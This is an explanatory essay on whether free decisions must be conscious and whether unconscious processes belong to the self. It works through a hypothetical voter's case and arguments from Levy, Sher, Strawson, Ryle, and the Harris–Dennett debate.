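# Free will, unconscious decisions and the boundary of the self

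## What free will, consciousness and ownership mean here

Free will is the control over their actions that people need to be responsible for them, according to the definition that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as standard. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, mostly over whether anyone could have such control if earlier causes determine everything that happens. Since the 1980s psychologists and neuroscientists have raised a different worry, that much of what goes into a decision seems to happen unconsciously, meaning that the person can neither report it nor use it in deliberate reasoning at the time. Whether this reduces free will depends on how much a person has to be conscious of when deciding, and on whether unconscious processes count as part of the person.

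Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues (2022), in *Free will without consciousness?*, describe an everyday case that raises both issues. A voter enters a polling booth intending to vote for one candidate, hesitates, thinks it over for a few minutes and votes for another. Nobody has pressed her, and it feels as though she has simply changed her mind. Later she learns that the width-to-height ratio of the candidates' faces, or perhaps the position of their names on the ballot, helped to sway her, though she would never have counted either as a reason.

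The voter is hypothetical, and the findings behind the example concern smaller choices than how to vote. People choose a snack bar more often when it is in the middle of a display than when it is at the side, and they are more likely to pick a wide-faced person for a football team than for a chess team. Critics have attacked much of the wider research on unconscious influence. Mudrik and colleagues accept the findings for the sake of argument and ask what would follow from them.

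The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the voter had to be conscious of something (the face, its influence on her, or the moment of making up her mind) for her choice to be free. The second is whether the process that led from the face to her preference was hers, in the way that her views on taxation are hers, or merely happened inside her head.

Whether an action is free, whether it is conscious and whether it is the person's own are questions that can have different answers. Woodward, in *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action*, gives the example of a basketball player who is setting up a shot, sees an open teammate out of the corner of her eye and passes without thinking. It would be odd to say that the pass was not hers, even though she did not consciously decide to make it. People can also be conscious of an influence on their behavior without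 seeing it as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes a man named Luke whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outside. Luke may know well what keeps him indoors and still regard it as an affliction that is no part of what he wants.

### Control, source and alternatives

Some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. The responsibility they usually have in mind involves what Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, a person deserves blame simply for having done something while understanding its moral status, whether or not the blame would deter or reform anyone. Suppose the voter's new candidate is an open bigot and her friends blame her for voting that way. She voted freely, in this sense, if she had the control she would need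 to deserve their blame.

*Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* names the two usual accounts of that control in its title. On the leeway conception, the vote was up to her because she could have done otherwise. On the sourcehood conception, it was up to her because she was its source in the right way. Many philosophers think control requires both.

"Could have done otherwise" can be read in more than one way. An old analysis treats it as a conditional, on which the voter could have stuck with her first candidate if she would have done so had she chosen to. Luke would go outside if he chose to, because he would make that choice only if his phobia had weakened. The analysis therefore counts him as able to go out, which seems wrong. A stricter reading asks whether a different choice was still possible given everything up to the moment of choice, including Luke's phobia and the voter's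 susceptibility to faces. This reading counts Luke as unable to go out, but if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, it also implies that nobody could ever have done otherwise.

The best-known argument that responsibility depends mainly on the source of a decision comes from Harry Frankfurt. In John Martin Fischer's version, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Bush, the device will make him decide to vote for Clinton. Jones decides to vote for Clinton on his own, and the device does nothing. He could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because of how he came to his decision.

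Critics reply with a dilemma. If Jones's lack of any inclination towards Bush guaranteed that he would decide for Clinton, factors beyond his control determined the decision, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility have no reason to call him responsible. If it did not guarantee this, he could still have decided for Bush, so he had an alternative. Defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and the dispute continues. Which conception is right makes a practical difference for the voter. If alternatives matter, we need to ask whether she could have resisted the face. If the source of the decision matters, we need to ask whether what moved her counts as her in the relevant sense.

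Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true. They think coercion, compulsion and brainwashing take freedom away but mere causation does not. Many say freedom depends on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity of a person, or of a process in that person, to recognise reasons for and against acting and to react to them.

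Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that people have free will and that free will requires some decisions to be undetermined. Nearly all of them agree that a free agent must respond to reasons, but they deny that this is enough if the past already determined the response.

Free will sceptics hold that people lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve praise or blame. Some base this view on determinism, but Galen Strawson's argument applies whether or not determinism is true. He argues that people act as they do because of how they are, so to be truly responsible they would have had to choose how they are, for reasons they had also chosen, and so on without end.

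The voter's case does not depend on who is right about determinism, because a process she knows nothing about would be equally hidden from her whether or not it was determined. Mudrik and colleagues therefore treat unconscious influence as a separate challenge, and Woodward also finds the question of consciousness largely independent of the dispute between compatibilists and their opponents.

Whether the voter chose freely depends on how much independence from outside influence one demands. In his book *Determined* (2023), the biologist Robert Sapolsky allows free will only if nothing outside a person's control has influenced the activity of that person's neurons. By that standard no one is free, and the voter was already unfree before she saw a face.

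Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, object that hardly anyone uses the words this way. They gave 197 Americans a set of short scenarios. In one, an advertisement for Hawaii made people slightly more likely to book a holiday there, and 87.3% of participants agreed that those who booked after seeing it have free will. In another, a drug and an implanted suggestion forced an honest man to decide to keep a $20 bill that a stranger had dropped, and 76.6% denied that he had free will in deciding. People evidently use "free will" in a way that allows for some influence but not for irresistible force. The advertising result is weaker evidence of this than it looks, though, because participants judged whether such people "have free will", and someone could agree that they do while doubting that this particular booking was free.

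### Urges, intentions and decisions

In the booth, the voter begins to feel drawn to the second candidate. She has an urge in the broad sense that Haggard, Mele and colleagues use in *Free Will Lexicon*, meaning that she wants to do something. She could feel this urge and still vote as planned. Researchers also use "urge" more narrowly for the conscious sensation of being about to move, which direct brain stimulation can produce in someone who never meant to move.

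A person with an intention is settled on doing something, at least for the time being. A decision is the momentary act of forming an intention when one is unsettled about what to do. In the scheme Brass, Furstenberg and Mele set out in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, the voter's minutes of thought come before her decision and are not part of it. Deciding is a mental action, and marking the ballot afterwards is an overt one. Intentions can also arise without a decision. A man who unlocks his office door on a normal morning intends to unlock it, but he hasn't decided to, because he was never in doubt about it.

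Alfred Mele, in his chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), points out that participants in timing studies report when an experience begins, and that researchers variously call this experience an urge, an intention or a decision. The choice of word affects what one can conclude from Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity builds up before people report the experience. If they are reporting only an urge, they may not have decided yet.

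Some philosophers doubt that deciding is something a person does. Shepherd (2014) explains why in *Deciding as Intentional Action*. A basketball player who drives to the basket for a hook shot has a plan of the shot, and the plan guides the movement. Someone trying to make up her mind has only the intention to decide what to do, which cannot steer her towards one option over another, so it is unclear what her control consists of at the moment she decides. Strawson concludes that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, events in which an intention arrives. Shepherd thinks the problem can be solved, and looks for the solution in the skill and attention with which people deliberate. If Strawson is right, the decision happened to the voter, and any control she had must lie in her few minutes of thinking.

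A proximal decision is a decision to act now, and a distal decision is a decision to act later. If the voter had decided weeks earlier to support her first candidate, that decision was distal. Her decision in the booth was proximal, like the decisions Libet studied.

Decisions also differ in whether they rest on reasons. A deliberate decision does, while an arbitrary one selects between options that reasons do not separate (philosophers also call these choosing and picking). *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* describes arbitrary decisions as "purposeless, unreasoned, and without consequences", and compares them with decisions about donating $1,000 to non-profit organisations. The voter's change of mind was deliberate. If, further down the ballot, she ticks the upper of two names for county surveyor without having heard of either person, she is close to picking. The order of the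 names may well have influenced her there too, but it did not override her reasons, because she had none for preferring either candidate.

### What the voter was conscious of

"Conscious" is at least as ambiguous as "free". Haggard and colleagues distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what a state feels like to the person in it, from access consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning and guiding action. Mudrik and colleagues are mainly interested in access consciousness. They distinguish five ways consciousness can enter into a decision and subdivide two of them. Consciousness enters into the voter's decision in only some of these ways.

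| Kind of consciousness | Does the voter have it? |
|---|---|
| Being awake and able to have experiences at all | Yes |
| Awareness of outside factors that influence the choice | Yes: she saw the faces and the order of the names |
| Awareness of inner factors, such as tiredness | Perhaps not: she may be tired without noticing |
| Awareness of the outcome and of carrying it out | Yes: she knows whom she voted for |
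| Awareness of the link between the factors and the outcome | No: she had no idea that the face or the ballot order counted |
| Awareness of deciding | Yes: she spent several minutes at it |
| Awareness that she is deciding consciously | Probably not: people seldom think about this |

Small changes to the story would alter the answers. A driver who turns left out of habit on a familiar road, while thinking about something else, is probably not aware of deciding anything. Woodward imagines a stingy viewer who makes a generous donation after watching a charity's advertisement that flashed the word "GIVE" too briefly for conscious processing. This viewer is aware of deciding to donate and of donating, but not of the flashed word, whereas the voter saw the face and was unaware only of its effect on her.

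Mudrik and colleagues do not think that freedom requires everything in the table. Nobody could be aware of every factor behind a choice, because the factors have causes of their own, stretching back indefinitely. Awareness of deciding consciously also seems dispensable. Awareness of the outcome has a better claim, since a person can hardly reconsider a decision without knowing what it was. When they sorted about 60 experimental papers by the kind of consciousness that participants lacked, the commonest gap was the voter's: people did not know how a factor had affected their choice. (They had picked out key papers, so this is a rough guide to the field and no census.)

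They argue that such a gap matters to freedom for two reasons. One is control, because it is hard to correct for an influence without knowing about it. The other is reasons-responsiveness. A reason here is a consideration for or against doing something, and it need not be what explains the action. The width of a face may explain part of the vote, but the voter would not accept it as a reason for voting that way.

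Still, she may have been responding to other reasons too. If she would have switched back on hearing, just before voting, that the second candidate took bribes, then her choice still depended partly on her reasons. Responsiveness and control both come in degrees, and Mudrik and colleagues conclude that freedom may too. On their view, hidden influences of this kind can leave a choice less than fully free without making it unfree. They would consider her choice less free if she knew about the bias and had reason to resist it but could not.

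### What makes a process hers

None of this settles whether the face-reading process belonged to the voter. Ownership is the relation that makes a desire, thought or process the person's own, and not merely something that happens in that person. Being inside the head cannot be enough for ownership, because the surgeon's device was inside Jones's skull, and few people would have called the vote his if the device had produced it.

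Philosophers draw the boundary of the self in different places. Many compatibilists, beginning with Frankfurt and Gary Watson, divide a person's motives into internal ones, which she identifies with, and external ones, which she does not, even though they arise in her own mind. On this view, Luke's phobia is as much an obstacle to him as a locked door. Richard Taylor, a libertarian, took the stricter view that an event within a person, such as a nerve impulse, could not make an action that person's own unless he himself had caused the event.

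Another proposal ties ownership to consciousness, which makes the voter's two questions look like one. Woodward lays out the argument, which has two premises. The first is that the self, strictly speaking, is the conscious subject, and unconscious processes belong to it only derivatively. The second is that an action is free only if the agent produces it. It follows that only a conscious subject can produce a free action, and that whatever effect the face had on the voter counts as interference. This conclusion about consciousness depends on the premise about ownership, so someone who counts the voter's unconscious reading of faces as part of her can accept the rest of the argument and reject the conclusion.

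That would not restore all her freedom at once, because a habit can be fully hers and still be outside her control as long as she does not know about it. She can also judge each influence on her vote separately. She might stand by her preference for the second candidate, which she can defend on policy grounds, but be embarrassed by her trust in a certain kind of face, which tipped the balance.

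## The case that a free decision must be conscious, and the regress objection

People often excuse someone for an action because he did not know he was doing it. Woodward describes a driver who sets out for the grocery store at the weekend, lets his mind drift and discovers that he has taken his usual route to work. It seems wrong to say that he went that way of his own free will, because he was not aware of what he was doing. The voter in the polling booth was much more aware than this driver, and was unaware only of the effect of a face on the decision. Anyone who thinks free decisions must be conscious therefore has to say what the person must be conscious of, and why it matters.

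*Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) describes three main positions on whether people must be aware of the morally important facts about an action to be responsible for it. Some philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher, deny that they must. Neil Levy holds that they must, and that they are often aware enough. Gregg Caruso agrees with Levy about the requirement but worries that unconscious processes are so pervasive that few or no actions meet it. All of them write mainly about moral responsibility, but their arguments also apply to free will as long as free will means the control that responsibility requires.

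### The argument from control

The simplest argument for the requirement runs as follows.

1. A person acts freely only if she controls what she does.
2. To control an action she must be able to check it against her reasons, and to change or stop it if it fails the check.
3. Nobody can check, change or stop something she is unaware of.
4. So a person acts freely only in those respects in which she is aware of what she is doing.

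This fits the driver well, since he would have turned round at once if he had noticed where he was going. The third step is the weak one. Woodward mentions a slow-motion film of Matisse drawing, which shows him making many small choices in what looks like one confident stroke at normal speed. Matisse may not have been conscious of each choice, yet he was certainly controlling the line. A defender can answer that he was aware of drawing the edge of a leaf, and that his reasons to go on or stop applied at that level.

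That answer does not cover another of Woodward's cases. A man wants to stop reaching for his phone while driving, so he trains himself to squeeze the steering wheel whenever it vibrates. Eventually he squeezes even when his attention is elsewhere. He is unaware of the squeeze, but it is what he wanted himself to do. One could say the squeeze is unfree, because the point of a habit is to replace choosing with a default. Or one could say it is free, because he built the habit through consciously controlled practice and so controls the squeeze indirectly. The second reply is more believable, but it implies that the awareness that makes an action free may have occurred months earlier. It also does not apply to the voter, who never trained herself to trust a certain kind of face.

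### What Levy requires people to be aware of

Levy defends a more precise version of the requirement, which he calls the consciousness thesis, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). To deserve blame for a bad action, a person must be conscious of at least some of the facts that make it bad, under a description that brings out what is bad about them. The same applies to praise and the facts that make an action good. The relevant facts are those she believes to be true, even if she is wrong. If she takes her own umbrella believing it is a stranger's, she is conscious of her action as stealing, and her mistake does not excuse her.

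The thesis states only a necessary condition for responsibility. Levy thinks that nobody is responsible in the sense of basic desert, because luck rules it out, but he considers the thesis worth defending anyway, partly because it might persuade people to blame each other less. Like Mudrik and colleagues, he doesn't require people to be conscious of everything that shapes their behavior. He also doesn't require them to start their actions consciously, so he regards Libet's experiments as irrelevant to his thesis.

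Levy uses "consciousness" to mean roughly access consciousness. The information must come to mind readily, given ordinary cues and without a leading question, and it must be influencing what the person thinks or does at the time. A man who parks across his neighbor's driveway is aware that he is blocking her in if the thought would come to him readily and he is hurrying because of it, even if he isn't saying it to himself. A creature that processed information as people do but had no experiences would also be aware in Levy's sense.

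His main argument concerns what awareness does in the mind.

1. When a person is conscious of a piece of information, it becomes available to a wide range of systems in her brain. Information that she is not conscious of reaches far fewer.
2. She can assess a fact in the light of all her beliefs, values and commitments only if it is widely available in this way.
3. What is good or bad about her action expresses her own outlook only if she could assess it like that.
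4. She deserves praise or blame for it only if it expresses her outlook.
5. So she must be conscious of the facts that make the action good or bad.

The first premise comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed into a theory of the brain. Levy relies heavily on it, but his conclusion may not depend on the whole theory. Caruso prefers a different account, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a higher-order thought about it, but he still accepts something close to the consciousness thesis. The argument needs only the narrower claim that unconscious information does not interact with the full range of a person's attitudes.

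Levy makes a parallel argument to philosophers who tie responsibility to control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that a person has enough control when the process behind her action is receptive to reasons, including moral ones, in a regular pattern that others can understand, and would react to at least some of them. Levy contrasts this with an experienced driver changing gear. Each movement triggers the next, and the routine responds only to the cues that practice has built into it. Such routines can carry a sleepwalker through complex behavior, but a new and morally urgent fact will not interrupt them unless they already include a response to it. Levy concludes that only a conscious person is sensitive to a broad enough range of reasons.

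In an experiment at Princeton, researchers sent trainee priests across campus to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with no time pressure. The students presumably did not realize how strongly the hurry was affecting them. Levy still holds them responsible, because they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. But he excuses people whose hidden sexism leads them to prefer a male candidate for a job, because the sexism is what makes their decision wrong and they are unaware of it.

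The voter's responsibility depends on what is wrong with her vote. If she knows her new candidate is a bigot, she is responsible for voting for a bigot, however much the candidate's face influenced her. But if the only thing wrong with her vote is that she let a face sway her, she is not responsible for that.

Opponents reject the third and fourth premises. It is not obvious why an action must reflect a person's entire outlook before it reflects on her. *Experience and Autonomy*, a chapter that also gives conscious processes a central place in responsibility, allows that when unconscious influences lead someone to act against the values she endorses, she is still the one acting. Levy could agree that she acted but deny that she deserves blame. He would then need to explain why the self that can be blamed is so much narrower than the person.

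Another question is how many actions would meet the consciousness requirement. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility*, argues that if Levy is right, people are less responsible than they think. Levy agrees, but denies that hidden influences eliminate responsibility altogether, because in most everyday cases, like that of the hurrying students, people know the central features of what they are doing.

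### The regress of decisions

The regress objection applies to a common picture of free action, in which a person first consciously decides, and the decision then causes her body to move. Neither of the two arguments above involves a decision made in advance.

Thomas Hobbes used a version of the regress argument in the seventeenth century. If an action is free because it follows from the will, he reasoned, then a free act of will would have to follow from an earlier act of will, and so on without end. Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the theory that a voluntary action, such as pulling a trigger, differs from a twitch because an inner act called a volition causes it. Ryle asked whether the volition is itself voluntary. If it is not, the person could not help willing to pull the trigger, and it would be absurd to call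 the pull voluntary. If it is, the theory implies that an earlier volition caused it, that a still earlier one caused that, and so on.

Ryle made a similar argument against philosophers who supposed that to act intelligently is to think out what to do and then do it. People can think things out well or stupidly, so on their view an intelligent agent would first have to think out how to think, and so on, and would never begin.

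Applied to free decisions, the objection goes like this.

1. An act is free only if the person first made a free and conscious decision to perform it.
2. Deciding is itself an act.
3. So a decision is free only if the person first made a free and conscious decision to make it.
4. That earlier decision needs another before it, and nobody can complete an endless series of decisions.
5. So no act is free.

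One could try to stop the series by dropping the word "free" from the first premise, so that any conscious decision will do. The freedom of the act would then rest on a decision that was not itself free, which is the other half of Ryle's dilemma. A sceptic might accept the conclusion, much as Strawson accepts that nobody can ultimately choose how they are. Most philosophers reject the first premise because they think it requires something that no possible agent could have.

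Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder extended the objection in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012). They argue against the view that people act for reasons only because they deliberate, have deliberated, or could deliberate about what to do. They point out that deliberating is itself a voluntary activity that people do for reasons. The voter began to think things over because she felt unsure and the vote mattered to her, without first deliberating about whether to deliberate. If responding to those reasons had required an earlier round of deliberation, or even a possible one, she would have needed a further round to account for that one. They conclude that deliberation depends on more basic processes, neither deliberative nor voluntary, that already enable people to think and act for reasons.

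Arpaly and Schroeder's argument shows that the process behind a free action has to start with something the person did not decide to do. It leaves open whether she is conscious of that starting point, because something nonvoluntary can still be conscious. Someone who looks at a station clock and sees that her train leaves in two minutes does not choose to see it, but she is fully conscious of it.

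Philosophers also dispute the premise that deciding is an act. Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, lists deciding to go to the park alongside adding 67 and 78 as things a person can do intentionally. *Mental actions* argues that decisions are not actions, though many other mental processes are. If that is right, the regress never starts, because a decision doesn't need whatever makes acts free. But then it is hard to see why a free act must come from a decision.

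### Strawson's mental ballistics

Galen Strawson (2003) takes this line much further in *Mental ballistics*, arguing that very little of people's thinking is something they do. They can set their minds to a problem, concentrate, clear away distractions and bring their attention back when it wanders. Otherwise, they wait for thoughts to arrive. The title compares thinking to a projectile, which nobody steers once it is in the air.

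*Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) illustrates the idea with an arithmetic example. A woman decides to divide 1,216 by 8 and makes an effort. Some intermediate results come to her, and eventually the answer, 152. She chose to do the sum, but she could not have chosen to think "152" in particular, because she would have needed to know the answer already. Strawson thinks decisions arrive in the same way, so he counts them as reflexes.

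Seli objects that Strawson asks for too much control. Nobody produces the answer to a sum without relying on some process in between, but Seli argues that people lack such direct control even over the mental efforts that Strawson counts as actions. Someone who turns on a washing machine washes the clothes without steering each shirt, and in the same way the woman solves the problem without willing every step.

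Strawson also appeals to how thinking feels to him, but Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may be shaping his experience. One study gives this some support. People who press a button to produce a tone normally judge the two events to be closer together in time than they were, and psychologists use this effect as an indirect measure of the sense of control. The effect was weaker in participants who had read essays against free will. Strawson's views could therefore have dulled his sense of mental agency, but the study is not evidence that they have, and many people with no theory at all have waited for a name to come back to them.

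Strawson writes that thoughts that simply arrive are "not in any sense not our own, or less our own" for that reason. Seli replies that my library card is mine without being part of me, and that a person can feel she solved the sum herself only if the thoughts are part of her, which is a stronger relation. He suspects that Strawson denies this stronger relation, since Strawson has elsewhere described the self as nothing more than a subject of experience, which would leave unconscious calculation outside it.

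This matters for the argument from control. Suppose the woman's first answer is 125, but she notices that 8 times 125 is only 1,000, so she rejects it and tries again. Awareness is meant to allow this kind of checking. But on Strawson's account, she did not choose the thought that 125 must be wrong either. If the process behind that thought is part of her, she checked her own work. Otherwise, being conscious of the sum let her see the correction better but gave her no more control over it.

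### Awareness without a prior decision

The regress refutes the claim that a conscious decision must precede every free act, but it does not apply to Levy's thesis. Knowing that one is blocking a driveway is not a further act, so it requires no further decision. Levy also does not require people to be aware that they are aware.

The argument from control avoids the regress only if its second premise requires that a person be able to notice a problem with her action and respond to it, whether or not she looks for one. If she had to check each action before it could be free, she would also have to check her checking, because checking is itself an action.

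Asma (2022), in *The relationship between free will and consciousness*, goes further and rejects the view that consciousness matters to free will because it is one of the causes of action. Her opponents are mostly philosophers and psychologists who wanted to limit the threat to free will from Libet's experiments. They replied that even if a conscious urge does not cause a finger to move, conscious planning surely affects what people do later. Marc Slors, for instance, contrasts choosing an ice cream flavour with booking a flight. A person choosing between vanilla and strawberry may only be discovering a preference she already had, but to book a flight she has to bring together timetables, appointments and preferences. The intention she forms by doing so would not have existed without conscious thought.

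Asma grants that conscious thought is useful for this but denies that it is what makes an action self-determined. Her first argument uses an example from Donald Davidson. A climber intends to loosen his hold on a rope to rid himself of another man's weight, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His conscious intention caused the movement, but letting go was an accident. It would still have been an accident if he had formed the intention after careful reflection, so consciously forming an intention is not sufficient to make the resulting action self-determined.

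Her other example suggests that it is not necessary either. A woman considers taking the metro or her bicycle to work, and chooses the bicycle. By the fifth morning she cycles without thinking about it. It would be strange if she had determined for herself how to travel only on the day she was unsure. She also stops at red lights for a reason, without weighing whether to stop. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, likewise looks for an account of acting for reasons that does not depend on deliberation, and proposes that acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason.

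Asma replaces conscious causes with a person's understanding, while acting, of what she is doing and why. The cyclist has this understanding on the fifth morning as much as on the first. Levy's thesis likewise implies that, if the bicycle is stolen, she is as blameworthy on Friday as on Monday, as long as she would readily recall that it is stolen and avoids the owner's street for that reason.

The two views differ on whether a free agent must understand why she is acting. Levy requires only that she be aware of what makes the action good or bad. If she must also understand why she is acting, it matters how accurate her understanding has to be. The voter can explain why she switched candidates, and her explanation may be true, but it leaves out the face.

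### Lapses and the limits of awareness

Sher thinks that responsibility does not require even awareness of what one is doing. In *Who Knew?* (2009) he argues against the view that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing, which he calls the searchlight view. He describes nine people who seem responsible despite lacking such awareness. Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her own son, whom she takes for a burglar. Julian is piloting a ferry when his thoughts drift to his girlfriend, and he runs it onto rocks that are marked on the chart.

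Sher argues that the searchlight view seems natural because a person deciding what to do can take into account only what she is aware of. Other people judge her from outside, and they can see what she should have noticed. On his account, someone who does wrong without realizing it is responsible if she had evidence that the act was wrong, if her failure to recognize this fell below a standard that applied to her, and if the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her the person she is. The standard depends on what she was capable of noticing and what her duties required her to notice. Joliet's tendency to panic is part of her character, so Sher attributes the shooting to her even though she had no idea whom she was shooting.

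This needs a view of where the self ends. On Sher's view, a person consists of the physical and psychological states that together sustain her characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity. Many of these states are unconscious, but they belong to her because they contribute to her conscious life.

Levy answered an earlier version of the argument, in which Sher presented his account as keeping the link between responsibility and control. Levy objects that a person's character can explain a lapse without giving the person control over it. Julian's character may explain why he was not paying attention, but if so, it also explains why he was not in control of whether he hit the rocks. If Sher holds Julian responsible because the lapse reveals something about him, he is basing responsibility on self-expression instead of control. That view faces Levy's main argument, that a lapse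 reveals one part of a person's psychology that the rest had no chance to correct.

The first half of this answer is strong, but the second half will not persuade anyone who thinks that one part of a person's psychology, such as not caring enough about the passengers, can be sufficient for blame. Judgments about the cases probably won't settle the matter either, because "responsible" has several meanings. A reviewer of *Who Knew?* agrees that Julian is responsible, but wonders whether this means that he should lose his license or that his friends should think less of him. *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011) raises the related worry that Sher's account may justify only a fairly superficial kind of responsibility.

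Levy allows blame for some lapses, because the conscious choice behind an action can come earlier than the action. If Julian knew that his mind tended to wander at the wheel and chose to do nothing about it, he may be responsible for the accident because of that choice. If his mind had never wandered there before and he had no reason to expect it to, Levy has to say that Julian does not deserve blame for hitting the rocks, although the ferry company might still have good reason to take him off the boat.

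## Harris and Dennett on whether the self is a conscious witness or the whole brain

Sher's account counts much of a person's unconscious mind as part of the person. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, draws a much narrower boundary in *Free Will* (2012), a short book arguing that nobody has free will. One example is his choice of coffee over tea one morning. He wanted coffee more and nothing kept him from having it, but he could not say why he wanted it more that day. He writes that events in his brain made the choice for him, and that he, as the "conscious witness" of his thoughts and actions, could neither inspect nor influence those events.

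Laid out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this.

1. A person is the conscious witness of her thoughts, the subject who experiences them as they come.
2. The witness does not produce those thoughts. She finds out what she intends only when the intention appears.
3. So whatever does produce them, mostly unconscious activity in the brain, is something other than her.
4. So she is not the author of her thoughts, or of the actions they lead to.

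The second step is hard to deny, and it is close to Strawson's view that people wait for thoughts to arrive. If Harris had changed his mind and made tea, that impulse would have arisen in the same way. He thinks the same problem applies to planning ahead. Someone can clear the house of sweets to avoid eating dessert later, but she cannot know why she managed it today and not yesterday.

The case against free will depends on the first step. Without it, the unconscious events that led Harris to choose coffee could simply be him making up his mind.

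### Dennett's larger self

Daniel Dennett, a leading compatibilist, attacks that step in *Reflections on "Free Will"* (2014), his review of the book. He complains that Harris shrinks the self to a "dimensionless point". A self that small excludes almost everything, including the person's own reasoning. Harris had written that he, as the conscious witness, no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, than he causes his heart to beat. Dennett answers that the prefrontal cortex is part of the "I". Harris's sentence becomes plainly false if "my brain" replaces "I, as the conscious witness".

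Dennett had been working on this kind of compatibilism since *Elbow Room* (1984). In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he argued that the self is spread across the brain in space and time, and includes unconscious processes that cause behavior. He rejected what he calls the Cartesian Theater, an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner viewer. If there is no such place, there is no inner viewer waiting to receive decisions made elsewhere in the brain.

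Spreading the self over time matters as much as spreading it over the brain. Dennett grants that Harris could not influence the events that led him to drink coffee while they were having their effect, but he could have influenced them earlier, for instance by reminding himself to cut down. Once a serve is on its way, a tennis player cannot intervene in the unconscious process that selects a lob or a hard backhand, yet her strokes are voluntary and she controls them indirectly. A driver does not know in advance each thing she will do at the wheel, but she knows that she will do the right thing when the moment comes. Dennett thinks no form of control is more real than this.

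In general, a choice alters settings in the brain that the person cannot inspect, and those settings help determine her next choice, which alters them again. Woodward's driver with the steering-wheel habit exercised this kind of control. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell makes a related point against Sapolsky in *Undetermined* (2025), arguing that people "tune the algorithm" as they go to cope with new situations. Mitchell uses this to cast doubt on determinism, whereas Dennett thinks the control is real whether or not determinism is true.

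Harris mocks compatibilism as the creed that a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings. Dennett objects that a puppet has a puppeteer, while the causes behind most choices have no aims and don't steer anyone. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he argues that causation is different from control. Gravity helps cause a cannonball's path, but nobody controls the ball once it has left the gun. Someone flying a model aircraft by radio controls it and can correct for the wind.

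Dennett's argument works best for habits whose results people can see. A tennis player who sees the ball go out can practise until it stays in. The argument applies less well to the voter in the polling booth, because she sees nothing go wrong and so has no mistake to correct through practice.

### Harris's answer

Harris replied in an open letter, *The Marionette's Lament* (2014), which begins its argument by listing many points on which he and Dennett agree. Both think that earlier states of the world determine human behavior, and that adding randomness would make no difference to free will. Both accept that present thoughts influence later ones, that people can acquire skills and change, and that planning and responsiveness to reasons guide much of what people do. So Harris thinks conscious thought affects what people do, even if the coffee passage gives the opposite impression.

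Harris complains that Dennett has changed the subject. He says the problem of free will comes from the feeling, which most people have from moment to moment, that they are the conscious source of their thoughts and actions. He calls this a first-person fact because it concerns experience. Harris accepts that a person's whole brain makes her who she is, but he considers that a third-person fact. He argues that if she learns her choice was produced by events she could not see, feel or anticipate, this immediately challenges her sense of autonomy, and it is not enough for her to declare that those events are "also me".

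Harris compares compatibilists to people who comfort believers in Atlantis by telling them that it is really Sicily, when what excited people about Atlantis was an advanced civilization that vanished under the sea. Dennett prefers to compare free will to the sun, which people kept believing in after they learned that it does not go round the earth.

Eddy Nahmias (2012), in *Defining free will away*, had already accused Harris of keeping the dualism he rejects by assuming that if our brains do something, we don't do it. Harris denies having any such theory and says he was only distinguishing what people experience from what they do not.

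That defence leaves a gap in his argument. If the witness is just the part of a person's mental life that she can feel, it follows only that this part of her did not produce the wish for coffee. To conclude that she did not produce it, Harris would have to hold that she is nothing more than what she can feel, and he says he does not believe that. Failing to notice the causes of a wish is also different from noticing that it has none. Harris may be right that people feel like uncaused sources of their choices, but he relies mainly on introspection and on the objections people put to him. Nahmias points to a survey in which most participants said a man had free will even when a scanner could predict his vote from his brain activity.

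Harris has a stronger reply to the argument about control over time. He asks Dennett to imagine a four-year-old's first bit of self-control. Genes and surroundings that the child had no say in determine when it appears and to what degree, and everything the child later does with it starts from there. Dennett accepts this. He thinks nobody is *ultimately* responsible for how they are, but that people can still be largely responsible, just as they can know full well why they cleared out the sweets even if they can't trace the reasons back forever. Anyone who agrees with Strawson that responsibility requires self-creation will find this inadequate, but defining the self more broadly or narrowly would not meet that requirement either.

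### Why some motives feel like intruders

If the brain produces all of a person's motives, it is puzzling that some feel like her own doing and others like interference. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *Intuitive self-models 3. The Homunculus* (2024). He thinks people learn a simplified model of their own minds, much as they learn to predict animals and other people. In the usual version of this model, an inner agent, which Byrnes calls the Active Self, wants things and makes decisions.

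His explanation depends on the difference between thinking of something and thinking of oneself doing it. Either thought can be attractive, and an attractive thought tends to lead to planning. When a person likes the thought of herself doing something, she can notice that she is planning it and carry on, so she concludes that she wants it. When the thing attracts her but the thought of herself doing it does not, the attraction seems to come from outside her.

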